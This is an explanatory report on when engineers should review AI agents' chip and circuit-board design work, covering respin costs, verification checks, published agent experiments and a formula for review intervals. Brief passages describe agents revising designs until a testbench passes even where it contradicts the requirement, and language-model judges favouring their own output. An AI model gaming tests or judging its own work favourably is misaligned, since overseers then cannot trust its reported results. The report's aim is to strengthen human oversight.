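# When a person should check an AI agent's work in hardware development

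## What a mistake costs at each stage of hardware development

Hardware development turns a description of what an electronic device should do into a physical object, usually a chip or a circuit board. For most of the process, the design exists only as files, which engineers can change and test repeatedly at little cost beyond their time. Then the team pays a factory to make the device. After that, most corrections require paying the factory again and waiting for it again.

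AI systems now do part of the work on those files. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on their results. An agent with a simulator can go through many iterations without a person checking its work. In each iteration, it changes the design, tests it and uses the result to decide the next change. OpenAI says its own models sped up work on Jalapeño, an AI chip that went from initial design to factory release in nine months. When a person should check such work depends on what a mistake costs at each stage.

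### From specification to finished chip

A chip project starts with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and within what power and size limits. Designers then write RTL (register-transfer level), the code that describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. They test it in a simulator with a testbench, the code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. This simulation is an automated check, a test that software runs with no person involved. A test of a single block of the chip can finish in minutes, and if it fails, the designer or the agent edits a few lines and tries again. The full set of tests for a large chip may take a night or longer.

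Once the RTL passes, software converts it into a network of elementary circuits, and layout gives every circuit a position and every wire a path. Layout of a large block takes hours or days of computing, so changing the RTL at this point is already a nuisance. The design must then pass sign-off, the final set of checks and approvals before its release for fabrication. The checks include whether signals arrive on time and whether the shapes on each layer follow the factory's rules.

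Tape-out is the release of the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and then spends months building up those layers on silicon wafers. When the first chips come back, engineers power them up in a laboratory to check whether the real circuit behaves like the simulated one. If they find an unacceptable error, they need a respin, which is another fabrication run to correct it.

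### From schematic to first power-up

A circuit board holds chips and other components and connects them with copper tracks. The designer first draws a schematic, a diagram of which pin connects to which, and software can check it for unconnected pins and similar mistakes almost immediately. In layout, the designer places the components and routes the tracks. A design-rule check then compares widths and spacings with what the board factory can make. These steps are about as easy to repeat as RTL simulation.

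The team then orders the bare boards, buys the components and has an assembler solder them on. At first power-up, an engineer measures the supply voltages and tries each function. The engineer can fix some errors by cutting a track and soldering on a wire, but if a connector does not fit its holes, the team usually needs a new board.

For both products, the cost of changing a decision rises sharply at one moment. A checkpoint is a point where the agent's work stops until a person has reviewed it. A gate is a checkpoint just before a commitment that is costly or impossible to undo. The fabrication order is the clearest example of such a commitment.

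### What a respin costs

Most published figures for boards come from companies that sell software or data to board designers, and these companies have a reason to make respins look expensive. *The Hidden Cost of PCB Design Spins*, published by EMA, which sells board-design tools, cites industry estimates of $10,000 to $50,000 for one respin of a moderately complex high-speed board, with a delay of about four weeks. In its example, a team making an interface card pays $12,000 for ten rush-built prototypes and $24,000 for three engineers to spend 80 hours each on the problem at $100 an hour. The launch slips by a month, which costs the company another $50,000 in lost margin. The total of $86,000 is well above the cited range because it includes that lost margin. If something else were already holding up the launch, the respin might cost little more than the $36,000 for prototypes and engineering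 time.

Other vendors give similar figures. *Fragmented Feedback Loops* (Weglarz, 2024), an article for the toolmaker Altium, cites a Lifecycle Insights finding that companies average 2.8 board respins per project at $46,000 each, or about $129,000 in total. In the survey behind Accuris' *The Cost of Inaction* (2026), 46% of respondents said that changing a single component after the design freeze, when the design is supposed to be final, costs more than $50,000 on average.

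A mistake can be expensive even before the factory has made anything. In an article that Siemens published, Partida, of the board manufacturer Summit Interconnect, said that a bad dimension found when the customer hands over its files can cost that customer $30,000, because it has to revise the design and take it through every internal approval again.

Chips cost far more. Reuters reported in 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and that the finished chip takes roughly six months to arrive, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Set To Finalize First Custom Chip Design This Year*. OpenAI's design was for a 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced. If the first chip failed, the engineers would have to diagnose the fault and tape out again, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification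 at Siemens, which sells chip-design software, says in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the mask set alone costs tens of millions of dollars at 3 nanometres.

These prices are at the top of the market. Masks for older processes are much cheaper, and some respins change only a few masks. The wait is harder to avoid, and six months is long compared with Jalapeño's nine-month design. If agents keep shortening design work, manufacturing will take up a larger share of the schedule, and a respin will add proportionally more to it.

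### How often the first chip works

First-silicon success means that the first fabricated version of a chip is good enough to go into production. The usual source for how often this happens is a survey by Siemens EDA, Siemens' chip-design software business, and the Wilson Research Group. The share of respondents on chip projects who reported first-silicon success fell from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. It then fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in the 2026 edition, according to Foster in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

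Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, 320 working on chips with fixed circuits (IC/ASIC) and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Five percent of the IC/ASIC group is 16 people. Participation was particularly strong from projects on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are large and difficult designs, so the 5% figure is not a reliable estimate for a team making a small sensor chip.

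The long decline is also less smooth than it looks in the series. Until 2022 the organisers recruited participants from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site. In 2024 they switched to a firm that supplies survey participants, and screened people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises caution in comparing exact values from before and after the switch. The fall from 24% to 14% may be partly due to this change in who answered. The fall from 14.4% to 5% came after the switch, although some questions in the 2024 survey had an unusually high share of missing answers.

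The cause is also unknown. Foster, writing for Siemens, warns that the study does not establish that any single factor, such as processor content, AI acceleration or security requirements, lowers first-silicon success. He suspects that verification, the search for errors before fabrication, has outgrown its traditional scope. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how that could happen. A product can fail when its parts run together under real operating conditions, even if every block is correct, all the planned tests are complete and the software starts up on an emulated chip. This account is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it, and Siemens sells tools for the problem.

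The 95% figure includes projects that budgeted for a second version and made one, so it is not a rate of disaster. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another toolmaker, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

Siemens EDA's survey found that chip teams spend an average of 49% of project time on verification, and errors still get through. An error that passes a check meant to catch it and turns up later is called an escape. Among the FPGA respondents who answered the question, 98% reported at least one non-trivial escape into production. An FPGA team can often fix such a bug by loading a new configuration, but a team with a fixed chip has to work around it in software or pay for a respin.

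### The claim that late errors cost more

Engineers have long believed that an error costs more the later they find it. The best-known evidence comes from software. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, described the effect in 1976, and in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* he plotted a curve from data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1. They added that good architecture can lower the ratio even on large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

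The cost of fixing an error appears to rise just as steeply in physical systems. Stecklein and colleagues at NASA set the cost of correcting a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit. The same error costs 3 to 8 units if found during design, 7 to 16 during manufacturing, 21 to 78 during integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. That last range is too wide to plan with. Hardware engineers also share charts in which a bug costs ten times more with each phase, but the chip-verification paper *The Cost of SoC Bugs* points out that nearly all such charts omit what they count as the cost and when the error entered the design.

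Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) made the strongest challenge to the rule in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*. They first traced the rule's citations back and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm's book or related works. Of the nine sources listed in a table in the NASA report, they judged that only Boehm's book rested on real project data and that four others were fictitious examples.

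The researchers then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each error was introduced and removed. For each phase, the researchers divided the time a team spent removing errors by the number it removed. Design errors took a median of 11 minutes to resolve in design review and 13 in system test. Requirements errors went from 13 minutes in requirements review to 33 in integration testing, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The only comparison that passed their statistical tests was for planning errors, which took 24 minutes in unit testing, three times the 8 minutes they took in requirements review.

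Other work leaves the software question open. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) cites a literature survey that found only ten papers that tested the belief, five of which supported it.

How much of this carries over to hardware? The cost of correcting an error has two parts, the labour of finding and changing the faulty piece and the price of making the product again:

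cost of correction = labour + remaking

Menzies and colleagues measured the labour. The cost of remaking the product is close to zero at every stage for software, since rebuilding a program takes only computing time. For a chip or a board, it is close to zero until the fabrication order, and then it jumps. In EMA's example, an engineer who corrects a wrong connection in the schematic in one hour costs $100. The same error in ten assembled prototypes could cost $36,000 before any lost sales, or 360 times as much, and $12,000 of that is the factory's bill. So even if labour were as flat in hardware as it was in those 171 projects, an error would still cost more to fix after the fabrication order than before it. Menzies and colleagues allow for a similar possibility when they write that early bad decisions about the basic architecture of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change.

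In hardware, though, the cost of a mistake jumps at one point instead of rising steadily as the tenfold charts show. The large expense comes when the first error that nobody can work around gets through and forces a respin. The factory charges the same for a respin however many errors it fixes, so the team can correct everything else it has found in the same run for little more than the cost of labour.

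An agent would do most of its work in the long stretch before fabrication. In the software projects, a mistake found in week six took about as much effort to fix as one found in week one. This is weak evidence that early review matters little for an agent that works for days with nobody checking, because the people in those projects checked their work all the time. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work against a checklist and colleagues then inspect it, phase by phase. These teams removed 44% of their errors before anyone wrote code. The projects were also mostly short, with a median of about two months, and the data stop before delivery.

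Suppose an agent misreads the line of the specification that defines how a block should behave when its buffer is full. It bases both the RTL and the testbench on that misreading, so the simulation passes. Later blocks rely on the wrong behaviour, and layout carries it into the physical design. A person who catches the misreading on the first day can correct it in minutes. After two hundred iterations, someone has to find out which later work depended on it. After tape-out, the correction may need a respin.

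A person could have caught the mistake by reading the work every hour, but each review takes a skilled engineer's time and holds up the agent. The people in charge can change the review interval, which is the number of agent steps or iterations between two checkpoints. They can also add triggered stops, which are unscheduled checkpoints that occur when a stated condition is met, such as a changed requirement. Fewer reviews of either kind save time but give an error longer to spread into later work.

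## What automated checks can settle between iterations

Between two checkpoints, only automated checks can stop an agent from building on its own errors. Most of these checks are older than the agents. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate chip-design software, all now sell design agents, and the established tools still check those agents' work, as Downing reported in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026).

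An automated check can settle whether the design agrees with something else, such as a reference program, a factory's rules or a target clock rate. People have to decide whether that reference, rule or target is right for the product.

### What each check establishes

In simulation, a testbench can feed the same inputs to the design and to a reference model, a program that engineers already trust, and report every difference in the outputs. For a processor, the reference is usually an instruction-set simulator, which carries out each instruction as the official manual defines it. If the outputs match, the design is right for the inputs tried, which are often a tiny share of the possible ones. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent from the chip-design start-up Verkor ran 918,000 tests on a circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. Two 32-bit inputs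 have about 18 billion billion combinations, so the tests covered roughly one in 20 trillion. The agent included values on which such circuits tend to fail, so the tests were more likely to catch errors than that ratio suggests.

A reference model also covers only part of a chip's behaviour. The chip company Tenstorrent offers a kit that compares a processor with a reference simulator step by step. The company planned to release a separate checker for memory consistency, the rules for the order in which one core's writes reach the other cores.

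Timing analysis checks whether signals get through a chip's logic fast enough. The chip's registers store new values at each tick of its clock, so signals have to reach them before the next tick. The software adds up the estimated delays along every path and compares each total with the time available. It needs no test inputs, so it covers paths that a simulation might never exercise, but it does not check whether the logic computes the right answer.

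Simulation can miss timing faults. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu (2026) had an agent take processors from a written description to a finished layout in four runs, which took 2 hours 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in model time altogether. In one run, the layout missed its target of 640 picoseconds per clock cycle by 6.65 picoseconds, with violations on 27 paths. It still passed all 40 functional tests because the simulation gave every circuit element a nominal delay instead of its real one.

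Rule checks, such as the design-rule check on a layout and the electrical-rule check on a schematic, test only structure. The electrical-rule check finds unconnected pins and similar faults. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check will confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the circuit specified in the datasheet. A datasheet is the manufacturer's document on what each pin does and what voltages it tolerates. A board that feeds a 3.3-volt signal into a 1.8-volt input can pass every width and spacing rule and still destroy the component.

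Layout-versus-schematic comparison checks that the layout matches the schematic, the circuit the designers meant to build. The software works out from the drawn shapes which transistors exist and which wires join them, then compares the result with the schematic. It finds missing wires and wires that touch by accident. If the schematic is wrong, a layout that reproduces the error still passes.

In formal proof, software tries to prove that a property holds for every permitted input and every state the circuit can reach. An engineer or an agent writes the property, for example that a full buffer never accepts another item. Because it covers every case, formal proof is good at finding errors that occur only when rare conditions coincide. OneSpin (2020), which sold formal tools, announced that its software had found bugs that simulation had missed in an open-source processor core. A statement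 published by RISC-V International describes bugs of this kind, which appear only with rare combinations of instructions, memory delays and register settings.

Both accounts are promotional, but the advantage they describe follows from the method. The method also has an inherent weakness, because a proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down and holds only under the stated assumptions about the inputs. The proved circuit can still fail if the rest of the product breaks one of those assumptions.

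Formal tools can also prove that two versions of a design, such as the RTL and the circuit produced from it, behave identically. Hsu compared these two versions only on the 40 tests and lists formal comparison as a next step.

### How Design Conductor built a processor

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), Verkor's first published result, shows how an agent can combine these checks. It describes an agent that went from a 219-word specification to the layout of a small processor, VerCore, in 12 hours without human help. The processor had to run the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open standard, plus multiplication, and average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The target clock rate was 1.6 GHz. Verkor also gave the agent the RISC-V manuals and Spike, the reference simulator for RISC-V.

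The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it before there was any code for a tool to test. For the multiplier, the reviewer was a subagent, a separate model session with a single task. It traced seven situations clock cycle by clock cycle, including a multiplication followed immediately by an addition that needs its result. It reported no critical issues, two major concerns and three minor ones, and approved the design.

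Next the agent wrote the RTL module by module, with a testbench for each. It assembled the processor only after every module passed, then ran whole programs on it and compared its register contents and memory traffic with Spike's.

This comparison exposed an error in VerCore's code. VerCore has a five-stage pipeline, so it fetches new instructions before it has finished the earlier ones. When the program jumps elsewhere, the processor has to discard, or flush, the instructions it fetched by mistake. In one test, the third value written should have gone to register 2, but VerCore wrote a different value to register 5. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table and traced the wrong write to an instruction just after a jump. VerCore had failed to flush that instruction, although the proposal called for a flush.

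Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed by reading the timing reports, changing the RTL and rerunning the layout. To decide how the processor should handle branches, it built and laid out some versions that lose one clock cycle at each branch taken and others that lose two. It chose the one-cycle version, which had a longer slowest path but could still run fast enough. A human team would rarely lay out several complete versions to settle one choice.

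Verkor stopped the agent after it had used a set amount of computing. The best version ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the specified 1.6 GHz. Timing analysis can measure the shortfall, but someone who knows what the processor is for has to decide whether it matters.

The timing result also depends on an assumption in the agent's specification that input signals arrive 70% of the way through each clock cycle. At 1.48 GHz a cycle lasts 676 picoseconds, which leaves the processor 203 picoseconds to use those signals. If the memory in the real product delivered its data at 80% instead, the processor would have 135 picoseconds and could fail at full speed, even though every timing report had been clean.

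### What the agent could not settle for itself

The agent sometimes reasoned badly about timing. RTL describes circuits that all operate at once, but the underlying models at times treated it like software that runs line by line. In one case the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the chip. In another, it started to restructure the whole pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. Krishna and colleagues report that the timing tools eventually corrected such errors, but that this took extra time and computing. A person checking every hour would have saved some of that time and computing, but even without those checks the errors would not have reached the finished layout unnoticed.

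A missing requirement is more dangerous because no tool reports it. When the specification lacked the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much less efficiently. Such a processor can still execute every instruction correctly and match Spike on every program. When the limit was included, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and met the target. The check was easy to build once someone had specified the limit. For such reasons, Krishna and colleagues believe it will "remain critical" to have experienced architects guide systems like theirs. Their view deserves some weight because Verkor has a commercial interest in needing fewer people.

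The company was more optimistic two months later, in May 2026, when Krishna and colleagues wrote that the second version of Design Conductor could develop its own specifications. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator for language models, starting from a research paper, an existing software version and a page of instructions. They also found that it sometimes set goals that were too aggressive, such as too high a clock rate, and that human review had become the main bottleneck. Their only remedy so far was for the designers to think through speed, power and area before the agent started.

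The agent had too few servers to simulate the accelerator on long inputs, so its full-system test used only 64 tokens of context, the text a language model handles at once. That test could have missed an error that appears only with long inputs. Krishna and colleagues say that better equipment could allow tests at 32,000 tokens.

The accelerator's outputs also differed slightly from the reference program's, because the hardware used less precise arithmetic to save space. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were acceptable rounding, but one came from a formula that was too inaccurate in some situations, and the agent replaced it. When a design only has to match its reference approximately, someone has to decide how much difference to allow, and a loose tolerance would have hidden that bug.

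None of this shows whether the chips would work. Nobody had fabricated VerCore as of April 2026, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* reported that Verkor planned to release the source code and demonstrate the processor on an FPGA. The company's May paper presents four more designs but no fabricated chip.

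VerCore's layout could not go to a factory because the agent drew it for ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Hsu used the same model and describes the results as "not foundry tape-out targets". To make VerCore, a team would have to redo the layout for a real process and rerun the timing and rule checks.

*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (2024) presents a processor that software derived from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The fabricated chip, Enlightenment-1, ran Linux, which is evidence that an automatically designed processor can work. But the method has little in common with an agent that reads a specification and writes code.

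### When the design and its test share a mistake

In the earlier example of the full buffer, the simulation passed because the RTL and the testbench were based on the same misreading. More tests from the same agent would not have helped, since the wrong behaviour would have passed those too.

Comparing VerCore with Spike protected it against much of this risk, because other people had written Spike from the official RISC-V definition. The comparison could reveal instructions the agent had misunderstood, but the agent's own module testbenches offered no such protection. Verkor's second system similarly compared the outputs of an encryption circuit it designed with an established encryption library and published test values. Most new blocks have no such outside reference, because nobody has built the same thing before.

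A long chain of checks can also depend on one outside reference. Hsu's agent first built a simple processor and checked it against Spike, then compared the later, faster designs with that simple processor. Hsu calls the simple processor the "unique trust anchor" and notes that the chain fails without it. The check against Spike compared how many instructions the processor and Spike had executed in the 40 tests. The difference was always 4,991, which Hsu attributes to overhead in Spike. A constant difference is good evidence that the two followed the same path, though two processors can execute the same number of instructions and still do different things.

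Some research systems derive both the design and its checks from the same specification. In the workflow described in *LLM-Enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026), one agent turns the requirements into a structured specification, a second writes the RTL from it, and a third writes the properties for formal proof. Language models also judge whether the specification covers the requirements. If the first agent misstates a requirement and these models miss the error, the RTL can satisfy a formal proof of the wrong behaviour.

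*LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that generate RTL and testbenches from a common specification. The researchers wrote separate testbenches by hand for seven complete systems and 29 of their parts, and the agents' designs passed all of them. MAGE, an earlier system that also writes its own tests, passed the tests for one of the seven systems and 19 of the parts. Generating designs and tests from the same specification therefore doesn't necessarily produce wrong designs, but the researchers could only show this with tests that the agents had not written.

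In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) ran MAGE on 210 sound problems from three public benchmarks. When MAGE had only its own testbench, 7 of its designs (3%) failed the benchmark's hidden test with one language model and 8 (4%) failed with another. Some of those designs may also have failed MAGE's own tests, so mistakes shared by the design and testbench may account for only part of these failures. The problems were small, and the models may have seen some of them in training, so a team should expect a higher failure rate on a new and complicated block.

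Even an independent test can be wrong. Li and colleagues found defects in 26 further benchmark problems. In nine of these, the written requirement and the testbench contradicted each other, so a design could pass only by departing from the requirement. When the testbench was hidden, MAGE passed none of the nine with one model and one of the nine with another. When it could revise its designs against the testbench, it passed six and eight, respectively. An agent that keeps revising until a test passes will tend to follow the test, even where it contradicts the requirement.

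### Formal proof and the specification behind it

Li and colleagues propose replacing the testbench with proof. They cite an earlier finding that 44.2% of AI-written designs that passed every testbench in RTLLM, a popular benchmark, failed formal verification. This is evidence that benchmark testbenches miss errors, but they are much less thorough than a professional chip team's. The figure also excludes designs that the testbenches rejected, so it isn't the share of errors they missed.

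One method, stepwise refinement, turns a precise description into a circuit through small steps and proves each one correct. A language model first translates the written requirements into a formal contract, a set of mathematical statements that the circuit must satisfy. The model then makes one design decision at a time. Software applies the decision only if a program called Dafny proves that the result still satisfies the contract. When no decisions remain, a rule-based translator produces the RTL.

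The paper's main example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The contract requires that the greatest common divisor of the two stored numbers never change. The model proposes subtracting the smaller number from the larger at each clock cycle, so that 18 and 12 become 6 and 12, then 6 and 6. Dafny proves that the subtraction leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. If the model instead requires the sum of the numbers to shrink at every cycle, Dafny finds this impossible once the two numbers are equal, and the model has to try something else.

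If Dafny, the refinement rules and the translator are sound, a mistake in a design decision can therefore reach the circuit only if the contract allows it. The proof does not catch mistakes in the contract itself. In this example, a circuit that does nothing would satisfy the contract, because the divisor of two numbers that never change stays the same. To keep the example short, Li and colleagues left out the requirement that the numbers must eventually become equal, and proved it separately. In a real project, a forgotten requirement would leave the same gap in the contract, and the proof would still succeed.

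Software checks the contract for invalid syntax, contradictions and outputs that no statement constrains. A second language model translates the contract back into ordinary language and compares it with the original requirements. This can catch careless translation, but the second model may misinterpret an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to confirm that the contract captures what they want.

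The results fit this division of labour. With the benchmark tests hidden, 202 of the 210 designs passed with one model and 201 with the other, about the same as MAGE's 203 and 202. When the researchers added the exact behaviour that the tests required to each problem statement, these rose to 205 and 204, which suggests that a few of the failures came from the contract. The method cannot handle some kinds of storage circuit, and engineers have to split up any design that uses more than one clock.

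The main benefit for a reviewer is having less to read. The contract is short, and each statement has a label linking it to the requirement it came from. An engineer who has to approve the specification anyway can compare these statements with the requirements one by one, instead of working out the intention behind hundreds of lines of RTL.

The method can also show when the agent should ask a question. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had the model list what the contract left open and produce five different designs for each defective problem. For the ambiguous problems, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other, although all of them satisfied the contract. A team could treat such a difference as a triggered stop, where a person decides what the requirement means. The researchers don't report how often sound problems also led to differing designs, so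 a team would need to measure the false alarms before relying on this check.

### AI reviewers

Rule checks can't catch many important circuit board errors, which are also hard to simulate. Finding them requires comparing every connection with datasheets that can each run to more than 100 pages. DRCY, a tool from AllSpice, which makes software for hardware engineers, automates a first pass of this comparison when an engineer submits a schematic for review.

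A selection agent sorts the components on each schematic page into groups that work together, such as a voltage regulator with its resistors and capacitors. A retrieval system finds the datasheet for each component and condenses the relevant pages into a list of pin functions, voltage limits and recommended circuits. Several review agents separately check the same group against this list, pin by pin. A consensus agent reconciles their findings, and a final agent merges findings that have the same cause. The engineer receives comments on the schematic, each with its reasoning and a link to the datasheet. Dumont and colleagues say that reviewing a typical ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

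Repeated runs help because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If one run overlooks a swapped pair of pins by chance, another may notice it. The benefit also depends on how the system combines the runs. If each of three independent runs has a 70% chance of finding a particular error, at least one will find it 97% of the time, but a majority will find it only 78% of the time. DRCY's consensus agent assigns higher confidence to findings that several runs report, and it checks a finding from a single run against the schematic and the datasheet before including it. This should report more real errors than a majority vote would, with fewer false alarms than accepting every finding.

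All the runs, however, work from the same condensed datasheet. Suppose the retrieval system swaps two pins when it condenses the document, and the designer has made the same swap in the schematic. Every review agent will then find the connection correct, and the consensus agent, which has the same information, will have no basis for rejecting that finding. DRCY scores each condensed datasheet and tries up to five times to get a better one, but its criteria mostly concern how complete the information is. By default it also uses a weaker language model for this step than for the review, and every run shares that model's errors.

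Dumont and colleagues report that large companies use DRCY, but they give no detection rate, so a team cannot tell from their paper how much human review DRCY could replace. A count of errors found is not enough either, because it leaves out the errors missed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm says AI-assisted security analyzer found 16 bugs in OpenRISC CPU core*, the security company Caspia announced that its AI-assisted checker had found 16 security bugs in about 32,000 lines of processor code in under a minute. Those 16 could be nearly all the security bugs in the code or only a tenth of them.

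A team can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in a finished design and counting how many the reviewer reports. Dumont and colleagues use a board with deliberate connection errors in their demonstration. The planted errors should include misreadings of a datasheet or a requirement, because a test with only simple wiring faults would make the reviewer look better than it is.

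Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output. This bias may be larger or smaller in hardware design, but it is a reason not to let an agent decide whether its own design is better than an engineer's. Where a simulation or timing analysis is available, it is a safer basis for that choice because its result does not depend on who made the design.

### How much another review adds

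Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of the errors in a design. If their misses are independent, the second catches 70% of what the first missed, so together they miss 9% of the errors.

Now suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to both, perhaps because both work from the same faulty datasheet summary. Each reviewer still catches 70% of all errors, so each must catch 70 of the 80 visible errors in every hundred and miss the other 10, or 12.5% of them. Together they miss all of the invisible errors and 12.5% of 12.5% of the visible ones:

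share missed = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125

That is about 21%, more than twice as many as before. With *k* reviews, the exponent is *k* instead of 2. As *k* grows, the second term quickly shrinks to almost nothing, but the 0.20 does not change.

| Number of reviews | Missed if reviews are independent | Missed if 20% of errors are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
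| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Each reviewer's catch rate is 70% in both cases, so the team can tell them apart only by comparing which errors each reviewer missed. If every run misses the same planted errors, more runs will not find them.

A different kind of check can find errors that repeated reviews of the same kind miss. In the second case, two reviews leave about 21 of 100 errors, including 20 that are invisible to that kind of review. A third review of the same kind would find one more, while a check that caught half of the invisible errors and nothing else would find ten. That check might be a simulation against a reference that somebody else wrote, or an engineer reading the original datasheet. People miss errors too, but an engineer who starts from the original document does not inherit the mistakes in the agent's summary of it.

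The 70% and 20% are illustrative, and the true figures will vary with the design and the reviewer. The invisible share is likely largest where every reviewer depends on one interpretation of the requirements, and smallest where an outside reference such as Spike exists. An agent can safely run longer between checkpoints on a block with such a reference than on a new block whose only tests were written by the agent.

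## Calculating how often a person should check

A person can partly calculate how long an agent should run before the next checkpoint. Short intervals waste time on reviews and long ones waste it on spoiled work, so the interval that wastes the least time is usually in between.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the chance that a step introduces an error the automated checks miss, *c* the cost of a review, *r* the cost of redoing a step and *k* the review interval in steps. Errors that the checks catch are left out of *p* because the agent can correct them without a person. Assume that an error spoils its own step and every later one until the next review, that the reviewer always finds the error and can see where it began, and that the agent then redoes the spoiled steps without a new mistake.

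The *j*th step after a review is sound only if none of the *j* steps so far introduced an error, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)ʲ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the agent will have to redo that step. Adding up these chances for all *k* steps gives the expected number of spoiled steps:

W(k) = k − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / p

Each interval costs one review plus the work of redoing W(k) steps, so the average overhead is

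cost per step = (c + rW(k)) / k

If *pk* is small, the chance of an error in any one interval is about *pk*, and the error spoils half the interval on average. W(k) is then close to pk²/2, and the cost per step is close to c/k + prk/2. The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the cost of redoing. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

k ≈ √(2c / (pr))

For example, an agent might make an undetected error in 1% of its steps, with each review taking 15 minutes and each redone step taking 6. The rule then gives a review every √500 ≈ 22 steps, which is a little over two hours of the agent's work. The table shows the overhead calculated with the exact formula.

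| Steps between reviews | Expected spoiled steps | Overhead per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 15.1 minutes |
| 5 | 0.15 | 3.2 minutes |
| 11 | 0.6 | 1.7 minutes |
| 22 | 2.4 | 1.3 minutes |
| 44 | 8.6 | 1.5 minutes |
| 100 | 37.2 | 2.4 minutes |

Reviewing every step is by far the worst choice here, because each review takes 15 minutes and protects only 6 minutes of work. Having the agent do everything twice would take less time. Overhead is lowest at 24 steps, but any interval from 16 to 35 steps raises it by less than a tenth. Doubling the interval from 22 steps adds 14% to the overhead and halving it adds 29%, so a team that is unsure loses less by checking too rarely than by checking too often, as long as the assumptions hold.

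*c* is not really constant, because a longer interval gives the reviewer more to read. If reading time grows in proportion to the number of steps, it adds the same amount per step at any interval, so it doesn't change the best interval. Only the fixed part of a review does, such as the time an engineer needs to put down other work and recall the design. If the fixed part takes 10 of the 15 minutes, the rule gives 18 steps.

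Better automated checks lower *p*, so a person can check less often. If a team adds a reference model such as Spike, and it catches three quarters of the errors that used to get through, the best interval doubles to about 45 steps.

Both costs must be in the same unit. Counting minutes treats an engineer's minute and an agent's minute as equal, which makes sense if the team is mainly worried about its schedule. In money, an engineer's minute costs far more. At the $100 an hour in EMA's example, a 15-minute review costs $25. Hsu's processor runs cost about $3.80 an hour in model time, or 38 cents for a six-minute step. At these prices, the rule gives an interval of about 114 steps between checks. An interval that long has a 68% chance of containing an error, so neither the approximation nor the assumption of a clean redo holds. Still, if nobody is waiting for the result, it can be cheaper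 to let an agent finish and discard a bad run than to have an engineer follow its progress.

### The same rule for saving a computer's work

Supercomputer operators face the same choice. A program may run for days, and when a machine fails, everything since the last save is lost. Saving also interrupts the computation. Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006 derived similar approximations for the best interval between saves, according to *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017). The simplest version is the Young–Daly formula:

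T ≈ √(2μC)

Here *μ* is the average time between failures and *C* is the time a save takes. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), a blog article on Daly's work, gives the example of 64 machines that each fail about once a year. If a save takes two minutes, the program should save every three hours.

This formula is the review rule measured in time instead of steps. If an agent makes one error per hundred steps and each step takes six minutes, it makes one error every 600 minutes. With 15 minutes per review, the formula gives an interval of √(2 × 600 × 15), which is about 134 minutes, or 22 steps. It has the same weakness as the review rule, since it holds only if the time between failures is much longer than a save takes. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme* recommends it only as a starting point for trying different intervals.

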